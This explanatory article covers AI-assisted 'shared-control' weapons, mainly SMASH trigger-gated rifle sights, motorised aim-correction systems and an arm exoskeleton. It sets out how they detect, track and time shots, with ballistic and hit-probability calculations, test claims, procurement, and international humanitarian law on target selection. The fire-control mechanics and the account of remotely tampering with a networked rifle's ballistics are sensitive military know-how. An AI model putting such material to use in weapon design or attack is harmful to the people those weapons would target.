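# Shared-Control Weapons: When AI Corrects a Human Operator's Aim or Motion

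## What is a weapon with shared control of aim?

In a weapon with shared control of aim, a person and a machine both shape the same shot. The person points the weapon and decides to fire. The machine corrects the aim, delays the shot until it will hit, or steers part of the motion. Engineers use the term "shared control" for any action that a person and a machine shape at the same time or in quick succession, such as steering a car with lane-keeping assistance.

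At Fort Sill, Oklahoma, the US military teaches soldiers to shoot down small drones with a rifle of this kind. In the procedure that *Drone busting* (Lange, 2025) describes, one operator jams the drone's radio link so that it hovers. A second operator raises a rifle with a computerised sight (from the SMASH family, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter) and presses a button to lock onto the drone. The sight then tracks the drone and computes corrections for it. The soldier squeezes the trigger, but the rifle does not fire yet. Crosshairs appear in the scope, and the soldier lines them up with the drone. Only when the computer calculates that a hit is likely does it signal the pistol grip to let the trigger travel the rest of the way. This can take from a few seconds to two minutes.

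That is a slight exaggeration, since the soldier picked the drone and the rifle fires only if the soldier squeezes the trigger. But the soldier does not choose the instant of firing. Holding back a shot in this way is called trigger gating, and the wait is called the release delay. Trigger gating relies on fire control, the sensing and calculation that determine where to point a weapon and when to fire it.

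### The steps of a shot

Most arguments about these weapons depend on which steps of a shot the machine has taken over. First, a person or machine has to *detect* an object, meaning notice that it is there, and *identify* it, for example as a drone or a bird, or as enemy or friendly. To *select* is to choose that object for attack (usually called target selection), and to *decide* is to commit to the attack. Then the weapon has to point the right way (*aim*) and the round has to leave it (*release*). Some munitions can still change course in flight, which adds a last step, *guide*.

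Six designs divide the work roughly like this:

| Design | Detect | Identify | Select | Decide | Aim | Release | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed aim point | Person | Person | Person | Person | Machine shows where to point, person points | Person | None |
| Trigger gating | Person, often with machine help | Person | Person | Person | Machine shows where to point, person points | Person pulls, machine sets the moment | None |
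| Motor-moved weapon | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person points, motors correct the barrel | Person | None |
| Motor-moved arm | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person points, motors steady the limb | Person | None |
| Terminal guidance | Person, through a camera | Person | Person marks the target | Person | Person flies the approach | Person launches | Machine |
| Brain–computer interface | Person | Person | Person, as decoded by machine | Person, as decoded by machine | Shared | Machine, on the decoded command | Depends on the weapon |

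Real products mix these designs, and the order of the steps can change. The pilot of a one-way attack drone launches it before finding the target, so the last human act is marking the target, and the drone flies the rest of the way itself. A brain–computer interface (BCI), which reads neural signals and turns them into commands, is the speculative design in this group. In principle, it could supply commands to any of the others.

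The designs differ in what a machine error can do. A soldier can ignore a displayed aim point. An error in trigger gating can stop or delay a shot, but it cannot send the bullet anywhere the soldier is not pointing the rifle. Motors can, because they move the barrel after the soldier has pointed it. Terminal guidance acts at the end of the flight, when the pilot may no longer have a working radio link to intervene. A BCI decodes the person's intention into a command, so a decoding error could in principle produce a shot the person never meant to take.

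What the six have in common is that a person does the identifying, and a person (give or take the decoding) selects the target.

### Guided munitions, decision support and autonomous weapons

Guided munitions correct their own course after release. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), a philosopher's account of what a weapon would have to know to act justifiably, describes an expert archer who controls a shot by sensing the wind and releasing the arrow in a lull. If the arrow had stabilisers that returned it to the path the archer set, then on Devitt's view the human would no longer control it, although it would still fly in accordance with human intent. Tomahawk cruise missiles likewise continue to a target that a human selected. A trigger-gated rifle is closer to the archer who waits for a lull, except that the machine times the shot. A drone with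 terminal guidance is a borderline case, because it is a piloted aircraft until the pilot marks the target and a guided munition from then on.

Devitt also ties control to the time between a decision and its consequences, because the world can change during that time. With an ordinary rifle, nearly all of that time is the bullet's flight. A release delay adds to it, and two minutes is long enough for somebody to walk into the line of fire. The soldier can presumably still let go of the trigger during the delay, since Smart Shooter's *One Shot* describes the user of one model as pulling and holding it until the system releases the round.

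Decision-support software leaves the weapon alone and works on the person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe it as computerised tools that inform a decision, whether by flagging objects, forecasting enemy movements or recommending an action. An autonomous weapon, in their definition, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A person may supervise it and keep an override, but the weapon functions without them. (It need not contain any AI either; some people class landmines as autonomous weapons.)

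When an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the error can lead directly to an attack. When decision-support software makes the same error, harm follows only if a person acts on it. In a shared-control weapon, the person is most likely to be the one who misidentifies the target, and the machine then makes the mistaken shot more accurate.

None of these borders is sharp. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the line between autonomous weapons and decision support can blur in practice, depending on how armed forces deploy them, and smart sights blur it further. The SMASH sight uses image processing to find a target in its field of view and draws a box around it, and the shooter then selects and locks, as Wasserbly (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes. The sight is, in effect, also a small decision-support system. Smart Shooter's product brochure *SMASH 3000* (2026) advertises target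 handoff from battle-management networks, so the suggestion can also come from outside the sight.

If the software boxes one of three people in view and the soldier, under fire, locks whatever is in the box, the soldier has formally selected the target, but the software has done much of the selecting. The lock could also slip to another person who crosses in front while the soldier already has the trigger down. The rifle could then fire at somebody no human selected. For that shot, a rifle that nobody designed as an autonomous weapon would come close to meeting Blanchard and Bruun's definition of one.

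### Gunsights, bombsights and the F-15

The arrangement is decades older than machine learning. A gunner firing at a crossing aircraft has to aim ahead of it, and the angle is roughly

lead angle ≈ ω × t

where ω is the rate at which the line of sight to the target turns and t is the bullet's time of flight. Take an aircraft crossing at 100 metres per second, 300 metres away, and a bullet that needs 0.4 seconds to get there. The aircraft moves 40 metres in that time, so the gunner has to aim more than seven degrees ahead, which is very hard to judge by eye.

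The British Mark I gyro gunsight, in production by mid-1941, did most of this calculation. According to the Science Museum Group's *Gyro gun sight*, its designers linked the aiming mark to a gyroscope, so that as long as the gunner kept the mark on the target, the guns pointed the right distance ahead. The gunner only had to estimate the range, which determines t. Poor optics kept the Mark I out of general use, but every later version used the same principle. The sight is a pure example of a displayed aim point, because it only computes where to aim and the gunner does everything else.

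The Norden bombsight, which American bombers carried in the Second World War, also controlled the release. One problem it solved was that the bombardier could see when the aircraft needed a small correction, but the pilot had the controls. *Bombing as a Technical Problem*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, explains that passing minor corrections over the intercom was very difficult even in training. Engineers therefore connected the sight to the autopilot. The bombardier entered the airspeed, altitude and wind and kept a telescope on the target, and a mechanical computer worked out the bomb's trajectory. According to Air University's *Once Top Secret WWII Bombsights See Light of Day*, the aircraft then flew on autopilot to the calculated position and released the bombs. As in the drone shot at Fort Sill, the crew chose the target and the machine timed the release.

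Bombs released automatically could still miss. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*, one in ten Norden-aimed bombs landed within 500 feet of its target in the October 1943 raid on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt.

In the early 1980s the US Air Force let the fire-control computer fly a fighter during the attack. Kopp (1982) explains in *Integrated Flight and Fire Control* that a pilot may notice a target's swerve half a second too late, and that the quick controls a fighter needs for hard manoeuvring make a pilot overcorrect when aiming finely. The test aircraft, a modified F-15, carried a pod with a television camera and a laser rangefinder. The pilot locked the pod onto a target and handed over control with a switch. The computer then turned the aircraft at the same rate as the line of sight to the target and reduced the remaining aiming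 error towards zero.

The pilot and computer could also split control of the aircraft's axes of motion. In one mode for strafing ground targets, the computer controlled pitch and yaw while the pilot controlled roll. In one bombing mode, the computer controlled roll and the pilot controlled pitch. The engineers limited the maneuvers the computer could command (in air combat, to no more than 6 g upwards), and a monitoring system returned control to the pilot if a critical part failed.

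In one automatic attack on a towed target 945 metres away, the F-15 scored 18 hits with 110 rounds in a burst of about a second. Kopp also repeats a claim that the system would make gunfights 24 times as lethal, but that figure is questionable because it multiplies three gains: four times as long to fire, three times as many hits, and half the time to the first hit. Multiplying them makes sense only if they are independent, and they surely overlap, since a pilot with longer to fire will score more hits.

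The F-15 went on to shoot down a target drone in a gun attack from the front quarter, according to General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986), a collection of papers on the successor programme. In that programme's F-16, the pilot could blend manual inputs into the automatic aiming, to improve it or to bias the gun, and could override the system in every axis. For bombing, the papers say the pilot still had to engage the system, designate or refine the target, and consent to weapon release. The word "consent" also describes the human's part in a trigger-gated shot rather well.

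### What machine vision added

These older machines had almost no information about their targets. The gyro gunsight responded to its own rate of turn, and the Norden computed a path to a point on the ground. The F-15's pod used the most information about its target, but its lock worked on contrast, so it followed a patch that stood out from the background without identifying what it was.

Machine vision works on the object. A program that has trained on many labelled images can sort what the camera sees into classes, such as "drone", and that is recognition. Tracking means finding the same object again in each new frame. Its shift from frame to frame, corrected for the camera's own movement, gives the turn rate ω that the wartime gunsight took from a gyroscope. (This is the general technique. Smart Shooter describes its own method only as image processing and machine learning, and its US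 manager, in Schogol (2026), in *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*, adds little beyond "computer vision, AI, and advanced algorithms".)

Fire control that once filled a pod on a fighter now fits in a 740-gram sight on an infantry rifle. The machine also now takes part in detection, the first step in the sequence, which the gunsight and the bombsight did not.

Recognising an object falls far short of identifying it as friendly, hostile or civilian. A quadcopter looks the same whoever is flying it. A picture of a man with a rifle does not show whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep, and the law treats the two very differently.

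### The legal ideas

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a party may attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the three IHL rules that matter most here.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and attackers may not target soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Distinction concerns the steps of identifying and selecting a target, so a perfectly aimed shot can violate it, and a stray shot that kills a civilian does not necessarily do so.

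Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected from it. Both are judged by what the attacker could reasonably foresee when deciding. A sight that calculates the chance of a hit does not make this comparison, because that chance is only one input to it.

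Precautions in attack are the steps that put the other two rules into practice. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics with the aim of keeping civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty continues during a release delay, so the soldier must keep watching for reasons to call off the shot while the machine waits to fire.

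A weapons review takes place well before a weapon is used in war. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Devitt lists the core questions: whether the weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, whether it can discriminate between combatants and non-combatants, and whether its users can control its effects. An ordinary rifle does no discriminating, so the second question is about the soldier, but if a sight boxes targets and times the shot, the question is also partly about the software.

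## How do smart scopes tell the shooter where to aim or decide when the rifle fires?

The shooter still holds the rifle with both displayed aim points and trigger gating, but displayed aim points are simpler.

### A corrected aim point: the M157

A bullet drops as it flies, so a shooter has to aim above a distant target. Take a bullet that averages 700 metres per second (an illustrative figure). It drops about 2.5 metres on the way to a target 500 metres away, and about 3.6 metres over 600 metres. A shooter who mistakes 600 metres for 500 will hit about 60 centimetres too low. (The miss is smaller than the difference between the two drops because the upward tilt of the barrel carries the bullet higher over the extra distance.)

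With the XM157, a scope from the American company Vortex Optics, the soldier no longer has to guess where to aim. The US Army mounts it on its new M7 rifle and M250 automatic rifle, and now calls it the M157. Militarnyi's *NGSW Weapons Has Received Negative Assessments* explains that the scope corrects the aim automatically, using a laser rangefinder, weather sensors and a digital compass. A corrected aiming mark then appears over the soldier's view. The soldier puts the mark on the target and pulls the trigger, which the scope does not affect.

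The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), watched soldiers use the scope in October 2023. According to DOT&E's *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, the soldiers rated its usability "below average/failing". The rifle and scope together also had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure, but DOT&E did not say which of the two caused the failures. The Army began issuing the scope five months later.

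It did a fuller assessment in October 2024, after technical changes. According to DOT&E's next report under the same title, complaints about the scope's ergonomics "persisted", and most of the M250s that carried it did not hold their zero, the alignment between sight and barrel. If the zero has shifted, the computer can put the mark in the wrong place even when it gets the range, air and drop right. However, soldiers consistently passed their shooting qualification and could engage targets at extended distances. Neither report gives a hit rate with and without the scope, so it is hard to tell how much the corrected aim point helps.

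### TrackingPoint and the first gated triggers

A shooter with the correct aim point can still miss by jerking the trigger or firing late. TrackingPoint, a company in Austin, Texas, tried to remove those errors as well. In 2013 it began selling a rifle with its scope wired to the trigger. The scope tracked the target, calculated the range and the bullet's path, and controlled how hard the shooter had to pull the trigger, so that the rifle fired when the aim was right. The US Army bought six of the systems for testing in 2014, and another optics company bought TrackingPoint in 2018.

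The rifle also had Wi-Fi, and two security researchers, Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger, showed that an outsider could use it to change the numbers in the ballistic calculation. Because the shooter aims using the mark in the scope, an outsider who moves that mark changes where the bullet goes. In one demonstration, the researchers made the computer treat an 11-gram bullet as if it weighed 33 kilograms, which ruined the aim.

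### How SMASH times a shot

SMASH, the sight in use at Fort Sill, is the most widely documented trigger-gated system. The Israeli military, which calls it the Dagger, gives the clearest account of a shot in an article by the IDF (2023), the Israel Defense Forces. With some details from Smart Shooter and from the Fort Sill instructors, the steps are these:

1. The soldier holds down a button near the front of the rifle. The sight searches its field of view and draws a rectangle around every potential target.
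2. The soldier picks one of the rectangles and lets go of the button. The sight locks onto that object and circles its centre of mass.
3. The sight follows the object from frame to frame and measures its speed and direction, allowing for the shooter's own movement.
4. The computer combines that motion with the ballistics of the rifle. It predicts where the object will be when a bullet gets there, and displays where to aim.
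5. The soldier squeezes the trigger while holding the aim. If the barrel is off, the trigger stops against a small barrier and the rifle does not fire.
6. When the barrel lines up with the predicted point, the barrier clears, the trigger completes its travel and the rifle fires.

Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, told the Israeli business paper Globes that soldiers used to call the system Fruit Ninja, after the video game, because they had to "swipe" over the target (*Bringing air force precision fire to light weapons*).

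SMASH works as an ordinary red-dot sight until the first step. Schogol (2025), in *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones*, reports that a double click switches it from ground targets to drones, so the soldier also tells the software what kind of object to look for. A rectangle means only that the software has found something of that kind. The IDF article claims that the sight "identifies the enemy within seconds", but the article ends with a plan to help soldiers recognise their own troops through the sight.

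Smart Shooter's 2026 brochure lists two functions, "Aim Suggest" and "Fire Lock". They are more likely to be stages of the same shot than separate modes, with the sight switching from suggesting an aim point to controlling when the rifle fires once the soldier releases the button. Both names appear under "Operational Flow", beside the instructions to press the button, release it, follow through and squeeze the trigger. Neither is among the listed main modes, which are a plain aiming dot, a day mode with projected markers and a night mode with a video display. People sometimes describe Aim Suggest as a separate mode that only displays an aim point, and this is still possible because the brochure defines neither term.

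The part that blocks the trigger is in a replacement pistol grip. Smart Shooter called it the "Fire Block Mechanism" in 2024 and the "Fire Timing Mechanism" by 2026. The earlier name better describes what the soldier feels, which is a blocked trigger.

A soldier who meets an enemy at five metres cannot wait for a calculation, so the gate needs a quick way out. The IDF explains that a slight shake of the weapon turns the system off and lets the soldier fire freely. Schogol likewise reports that shooters can unlock it and fire at will. The gate therefore binds the soldier only as long as the soldier accepts it. (It also seems possible to shake a rifle by accident, and then the next pull of the trigger would fire at once.)

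Arbel, another Israeli system, leaves the first shot to the shooter and controls when the follow-up shots fire. Kotlarski (2024) reports that it senses how the shooter aims just before the first shot, then releases the follow-up shots when the weapon is pointing in the best direction. This filters out movement caused by flinching, breathing and tired muscles. Arbel seems to take its reference from the shooter's own aim, whereas SMASH takes it from an object in a camera image. The makers promise that follow-up shots will be two to three times as accurate. Israeli soldiers first used Arbel in Gaza in October 2023.

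### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A drone crosses 100 metres away at 15 metres per second, and the bullet averages 850 metres per second.

time of flight = 100 / 850 ≈ 0.12 s

lead = 15 × 0.12 ≈ 1.8 m

If the drone is 30 centimetres wide, the shooter has to aim about six drone-widths in front of it, at empty sky. A displayed mark helps because there is nothing there to help the eye judge that distance.

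Even with the right lead, shots scatter. Suppose they scatter around the drone's centre in a circular Gaussian pattern, with a standard deviation of σ both horizontally and vertically. The chance that a shot lands within a distance r of the centre is then

P(hit) = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

For a drone 30 centimetres across, r is 0.15 metres. The result depends heavily on σ:

| Scatter σ | Chance of a hit |
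|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 12% |
| 0.20 m | 25% |
| 0.10 m | 68% |

Cutting the scatter to a third makes a hit more than five times as likely.

Trigger gating can improve the chance of a hit without steadying the shooter's hands. If the shooter's aim wobbles around the correct point with σ = 0.30 metres, the rifle is within 15 centimetres of that point 12% of the time. Without a gate, a shot fired at a random instant therefore has a 12% chance of hitting. A gate lets the rifle fire only during that 12% of the time.

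For a given shooter, a designer can make the shot more accurate only by making the average wait for the rifle to fire longer. If the aim took up a new random position twice a second (a crude assumption, since real aim drifts), a gate that opens within 15 centimetres of the correct point would make the shooter wait about four seconds on average. With a gate that opens only within 5 centimetres, the rifle would be ready to fire 1.4% of the time and the average wait would be 36 seconds. These figures make the delays at Fort Sill, which ranged from a few seconds to two minutes, less surprising.

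With a 5-centimetre gate, a steadier shooter (σ = 0.10 metres) waits about four seconds for the rifle to fire. Smart Shooter advertises that fatigue and stress no longer affect accuracy. If the gate works, that may well be true of the shots fired, but a tired soldier would have to wait longer for them.

A gate also cannot remove errors caused by variation in ammunition or by a drone turning after the bullet has left. A drone that swerves with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared moves 7 centimetres off its predicted path in the 0.12 seconds a bullet takes to travel 100 metres, and the bullet may still hit. At 200 metres, the flight takes at least twice as long, so the same swerve moves the drone at least 28 centimetres and the bullet misses. Scatter grows with distance too. A spread of 10 centimetres at 100 metres becomes 20 centimetres at 200 metres, which cuts the chance of a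 hit from 68% to 25% even if the drone flies straight.

### What the maker claims and what tests show

Smart Shooter's own figures have changed most for range. Its 2024 data sheet for the SMASH 3000 gave a range of up to 200 metres against small drones in daylight, but the 2026 brochure gives up to 100 metres. The brochure does not explain the lower figure, even though it advertises "superior performance in lock, track, and hit ranges". The company may have become more cautious, or it may be assuming a smaller drone. Both documents give a range of 300 metres for ground targets.

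A drone flying straight at a soldier at 15 metres per second covers 100 metres in under seven seconds, so even a ten-second release delay is too long. The two-minute shot at Fort Sill is possible because another soldier has already jammed the drone and left it hovering.

Other sources give higher figures. Egozi's *SmartShooter Further Expands AI-Powered Fire-Control Systems for Frontline Counter-Drone Operations* relays a company claim of a hit rate of up to 95% against small drones at 200 metres, and mentions successful trials at 400 metres. However, the claim is that SMASH can "increase hit probability by up to 95%", which could also mean a relative increase, such as from 40% to 78%. Calibre Defence's *DSEI UK 2025 SMASH 3000 for heavy machine guns unveiled* (2025) repeats the 95% as a reported hit rate and adds that this is presumably at 100 to 200 metres.

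A more modest chart in both of the company's data sheets shows trainees and experienced shooters using SMASH to hit a moving target at 100 metres with 80% of their first rounds, while standing without support. The chart is labelled "Sample test results" but doesn't give the number of shots or shooters. In The Algemeiner's *Israeli Startup Turns Small Arms Into ‘Smart’ Weapons to Take Down Drones* (2022), Mor attributed an 80% chance of a one-shot hit to army figures. The IDF says the sight quadruples a soldier's chances. The two claims would be consistent if soldiers with ordinary sights hit one time in five, so they may well come from the same tests.

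No independent test of SMASH's hit rate appears to be public. The closest is a Royal Netherlands Army trial in Austria, at ranges of up to 200 metres. According to Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials*, Smart Shooter said that the soldiers hit all 67 drones, hovering or moving, with up to three locked shots each. MilitaryLeak's *Dutch Army Tests Smart Shooter SMASH to Shoot Down Drones* (2021) reports fog and blowing snow during the trial, and says that an earlier Dutch trial took place in close cooperation with the company's Dutch partner.

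Taken at face value, this is a strong result. If every shot had the same independent chance of hitting, 67 hits out of 67 would be unlikely (less than one chance in twenty) unless that chance was at least about 65%. The result is easily consistent with the 80% claim. But although the army did the shooting, the manufacturer announced the score. The score also counts only locked shots, so it doesn't show how often the sight failed to lock or how long the soldiers waited for a release. Against an attacking drone, these could matter more than the hit rate.

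The US government has probably seen more test data. In April 2020, DOT&E gave the Pentagon's counter-drone office an independent analysis of test data to help it cut 28 fielded systems to seven. Wasserbly reports that the office selected SMASH in June 2020 for soldiers on foot to shoot down drones. Being shortlisted is a good sign for the sight, but it is little evidence of how often it hits.

Smart Shooter advertises minimal training, but an instructor at Fort Sill told Lange that it "takes a lot of time and practice". Students there practise in virtual reality and then shoot mostly at balloons tied to drones, partly because drones are expensive.

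There is little evidence from combat. The IDF reports that soldiers of the Golani Brigade's 51st Battalion brought down seven explosive-carrying drones within seconds, but not how many drones got through on other days. In the spring of 2026 Hezbollah was attacking Israeli troops in Lebanon with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot stop. A rifle can stop them, at least in principle, and Smart Shooter's US manager uses this as a selling point in Schogol. But the soldier has to hit such a drone in flight, because it cannot first be jammed into a hover. The military correspondent Fabian (2026) wrote in *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones* that no proper defence against these drones existed yet, although Israel had owned thousands of SMASH sights for years. Israel Hayom's *IDF seeks solutions amid fears of Hezbollah drone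 swarms* (2026) lists the sight among the stopgaps and adds that the security establishment does not consider it a "hermetic" response.

### Who uses SMASH

Israel was the first large customer. Boguslavsky (2023), in *Smash Sights Used by IDF Infantry Units Fighting in Gaza*, puts its purchases at about 2,250 sights by early 2018. Their first task that year was to shoot down incendiary kites and balloons from Gaza. Mor says the company had to rework its algorithm because the background was now sky. By late 2023 thousands of the sights were in use in the Gaza war, at about 30,000 shekels each according to Globes' *Innovative systems aid Israeli ground forces in Gaza*.

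Soldiers also use SMASH against people. The IDF promises "an almost guaranteed hit of an individual or an object that poses a threat". Mor says she has watched video recorded through the sights of soldiers fighting on 7 October 2023, including a wounded soldier who held off a squad of attackers alone at a few dozen metres. Who Profits, a research group that campaigns against the Israeli occupation, reports that infantry units use SMASH in Gaza and that the army uses a remote-controlled version for crowd control in the West Bank. Egozi's trade article *AI-Powered SMASH 3000 Fire Control System Selected for Australian Army Counter-Drone Evaluation* partly supports this account, reporting that remote stations at certain checkpoints can combine the tracking with non-lethal munitions. There do not seem to be public figures on how often soldiers have shot people using the sight, or whom they hit.

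Outside Israel, discussion of the sight is almost entirely about drones. OECD's *British Army Deploys AI-Enabled SMASH Tech to Target Drones* (2024) records that the British Army has adopted it for use against them. Australia chose it for an evaluation. According to Mor, the company has customers in 25 countries. US special operations forces had been testing the sight in Syria since 2019, according to Task & Purpose. Sales to the US military were still "in the hundreds" in October 2023. By September 2026, the company said thousands of the sights were in US service.

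The US orders have come quickly. Fox News reported the Army's contract of May 2025, and Ahronheim (2026), in *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*, lists those of 2026:

| Date | Buyer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Army | $13 million |
| March 2026 | Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | $2.4 million |
| May 2026 | Army | $10.7 million |
| June 2026 | Navy | $1.8 million |
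| June 2026 | Marine Corps | $3.4 million, up to $5.8 million with options |
| September 2026 | Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | up to $150 million |

Schogol reports that Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones, ordered just over 200 sights in March for $6.1 million. DroneXL (2026) describes an order for 210 sights for front-line troops, placed while Iranian drones were hitting US bases in the Middle East. The Marine Corps version, the SMASH 2000LE, is also called the SMASH 3000SA, according to sUAS News' *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (2026). The 2026 brochure, which gives a range of 100 metres, therefore probably describes something close to what the US is buying.

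The $150 million is a ceiling on orders over 36 months, and the contract doesn't commit the government to any particular amount (Globes, *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal*, 2026). Smart Shooter was one of ten companies to win such contracts that week, with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*, reports that the government had committed only $50 million across all ten and that the rest depended on Congress. Still, Smart Shooter's ceiling is about four times the revenue it estimated for all of 2025, and the company's shares rose 31% in a day.

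### Does the shooter still choose the target?

In June 2026 Egozi reported that Smart Shooter had expanded its use of AI across its sights. According to the article, Sharone Aloni, the company's head of research and development, said the AI helps troops by "automatically prioritizing and engaging the most critical threat at the moment of firing". Taken literally, this means that SMASH's software selects the target rather than only correcting a person's shot. If so, the legal consequences would depend on how the rules define an autonomous weapon.

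The shooter probably still chooses the target. According to the same article, "the shooter designates the target", and in the 2026 brochure users "select and confirm targets". In May 2026 the company's US manager said the user identifies the target, with or without guidance from a detection system, and locks onto it before SMASH does anything else. In March Mor told Globes that "this is not an autonomous system". No second source seems to have reported the threat ranking. Marketing language is also a poor guide, since *It's not a standard rifle Optic*, on Smart Shooter's own website, calls SMASH "an automatic targeting and firing system".

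Some sights may well rank targets all the same. When several drones approach at once, a sight that draws a box around each could highlight the nearest or fastest, though at least formally the soldier would still choose which one to lock. Mor told Globes that it is extremely difficult to work out who the real threat is under fire. She expects systems to rely more on algorithms in such situations, though she still considers human judgment essential.

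It would be quite different if the software could move the lock to another target after the soldier had started to squeeze the trigger. The phrase "at the moment of firing" allows that reading, although nothing else the company has published supports it. The assurances that came with the September contract do not settle whether the software can do this. According to Globes, "the decision to fire remains with the operator", and Ahronheim writes that operators keep "full decision authority" over the engagement. The Globes statement would be true even if the sight switched targets, because the soldier would still have decided to fire, though not at the person or drone the sight had switched to.

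## What happens when the machine moves the rifle, the arm or the munition?

Active aim correction uses motors to move the weapon or the shooter's arm, so unlike a gated trigger, it can change where the bullet goes. A guided munition steers itself after the shot.

### AimLock

Rice (2016), the Army engineer who managed the AimLock project, explains in the slides *'Active Stabilization' of Firearms by Optical Target Tracking* that the shooter holds a carriage with the grips, stock and optic, while the barrel and receiver move separately inside it. Software tracks the target through a camera and measures how far it is from the point of aim. Motors then turn the barrel to correct the difference, and the shooter pulls the trigger.

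According to the U.S. Army, the idea began as a hunting aid and now "largely takes the Soldier out of the loop". That phrase fairly describes the fine aiming. The software also searches the view for "known target profiles" and highlights them, but the shooter evaluates them.

AimLock mainly had to correct "shooter wobble", the sway of an unsupported rifle, which repeats about 1.5 times a second. The Army wanted to cut the resulting spread of shots by at least 10%, and ideally by 25%. Rice reports that both skilled and unskilled shooters hit more often and engaged targets sooner. Several times, a standing shooter nearly matched the system's accuracy on a bench rest. The slides don't give hit rates or the number of shooters.

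The system's weak point was delay. The camera, software and motors all take time, so each correction is slightly out of date. Suppose a rifle sways f times a second and the correction is perfect except that it arrives τ seconds late. Then

remaining wobble = 2 sin(π f τ) × original wobble

At 1.5 sways a second, a correction that is 50 milliseconds late removes a little over half of the wobble. At 80 milliseconds it removes about a quarter, which was the Army's goal. At 111 milliseconds it removes none, and a somewhat longer delay makes the wobble worse.

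The Army ran into this problem in live-fire tests. Testers fired from a fixed position, a moving ground vehicle and an aircraft. In the ground tests, groups of bullets landed further off target than the platform's speed and the bullets' flight time could explain. Rice blames digital delays that the software had not fully allowed for. The shots from the aircraft scattered very widely, possibly for the same reason.

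A delayed correction can shift a whole group of shots if the motion is steady. If a vehicle drives past a target at 5 metres per second and the correction is a tenth of a second late, every bullet lands half a metre off in the same direction. A standing shooter sways back and forth, so a delay should mostly scatter the shots. Software can allow for a constant delay by predicting ahead, but a delay that varies from shot to shot is harder to remove.

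An Army experimentation programme first tried the aim-stabilized gun in a live-fire exercise in December 2016, according to DSIAC's *U.S. Army Testing Aim-Stabilized Weapons* (2016). The following May, Rice showed a model at the Pentagon and said it was too heavy for soldiers to carry into the field. Lopez (2017), in *Auto-targeting technology to reduce 'aim error' in crew-served weapons*, reports that Rice expected the software to be used first in weapons mounted on boats, vehicles and helicopters, which have more room and power.

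### ZeroMark

ZeroMark, a New York company founded in 2022, moves the whole rifle by replacing its stock with a motorised one. The War Zone's *Marines Testing Counter-Drone Rifle Aiming System With Automatically Moving Stock* describes cameras and a laser scanner that track a drone, and a stock that shifts vertically and sideways. The shooter's hands hold the rifle further forward, so moving the shoulder end changes the rifle's angle.

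The company claims this makes hitting a small drone at 200 yards as easy as hitting a circle 60 feet (18 metres) across. A shooter could then point almost 3° to one side of the drone and still hit it. If the shooter's hands are 40 centimetres in front of the shoulder (an illustrative figure), the stock only has to move the butt about 2 centimetres to turn the rifle that far, which is quite feasible. Measuring the drone's position precisely enough while the rifle is moving is harder.

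Marines in Hawaii fired a rifle with the system in October 2024, but the published account does not give a hit rate. At a later demonstration in Virginia, participants shot down cheap target drones with a rifle and a shotgun. Axios' *ZeroMark shows off counter-drone gun gear* reports that some shots missed and that novices needed practice. ZeroMark's chief executive, Joel Anderson, said in one interview that a shooter who points in the general direction of a drone can leave the rest to the system, but he told Axios, "You still need to be aiming as if the system wasn't there."

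ZeroMark doesn't interfere with the trigger, so a shooter can fire before the motors have finished moving the rifle, whereas a trigger-gated rifle would delay the shot. The shooter should notice the correction, though, because the rifle moves against the shoulder and any sight fixed to it moves too. With AimLock, the optic stays with the shooter while the barrel turns. Unless a display shows where the barrel points, the shooter could be looking at one object while the barrel lines up with another.

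### MAXFAS

MAXFAS, an exoskeleton from the US Army Research Laboratory, steadies the shooter's arm. According to Popular Science's *New Army Exoskeleton Makes Soldiers’ Gunshots More Accurate*, moving the muzzle of an M16 by a sixteenth of an inch shifts the shot by more than 17 inches at 300 yards. Daniel Baechle, an engineer at the laboratory, based the device on a robot that retrains the arms of stroke patients. *Army researcher's interest in robotics leads to innovative device* (Brayboy, 2015) describes motors behind the wearer that pull on cables "as a puppeteer would". The cables run to light carbon-fibre braces on the arm.

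Sensors on the braces measure how the arm is turning, and the signal is the sum of two motions:

measured motion = voluntary motion + tremor

Voluntary aiming is slow, mostly below about two cycles a second, while the arm's natural tremor is mostly between 8 and 12. A filter that passes only slow changes gives an estimate of the voluntary motion, and the remainder is the tremor. The original plan was for the motors to cancel the tremor by pulling against it. By the formula above, a correction for a tremor of 10 cycles a second has to arrive within 17 milliseconds to help at all, and at 50 milliseconds it doubles the tremor. The software therefore has to predict the tremor rather than react to it.

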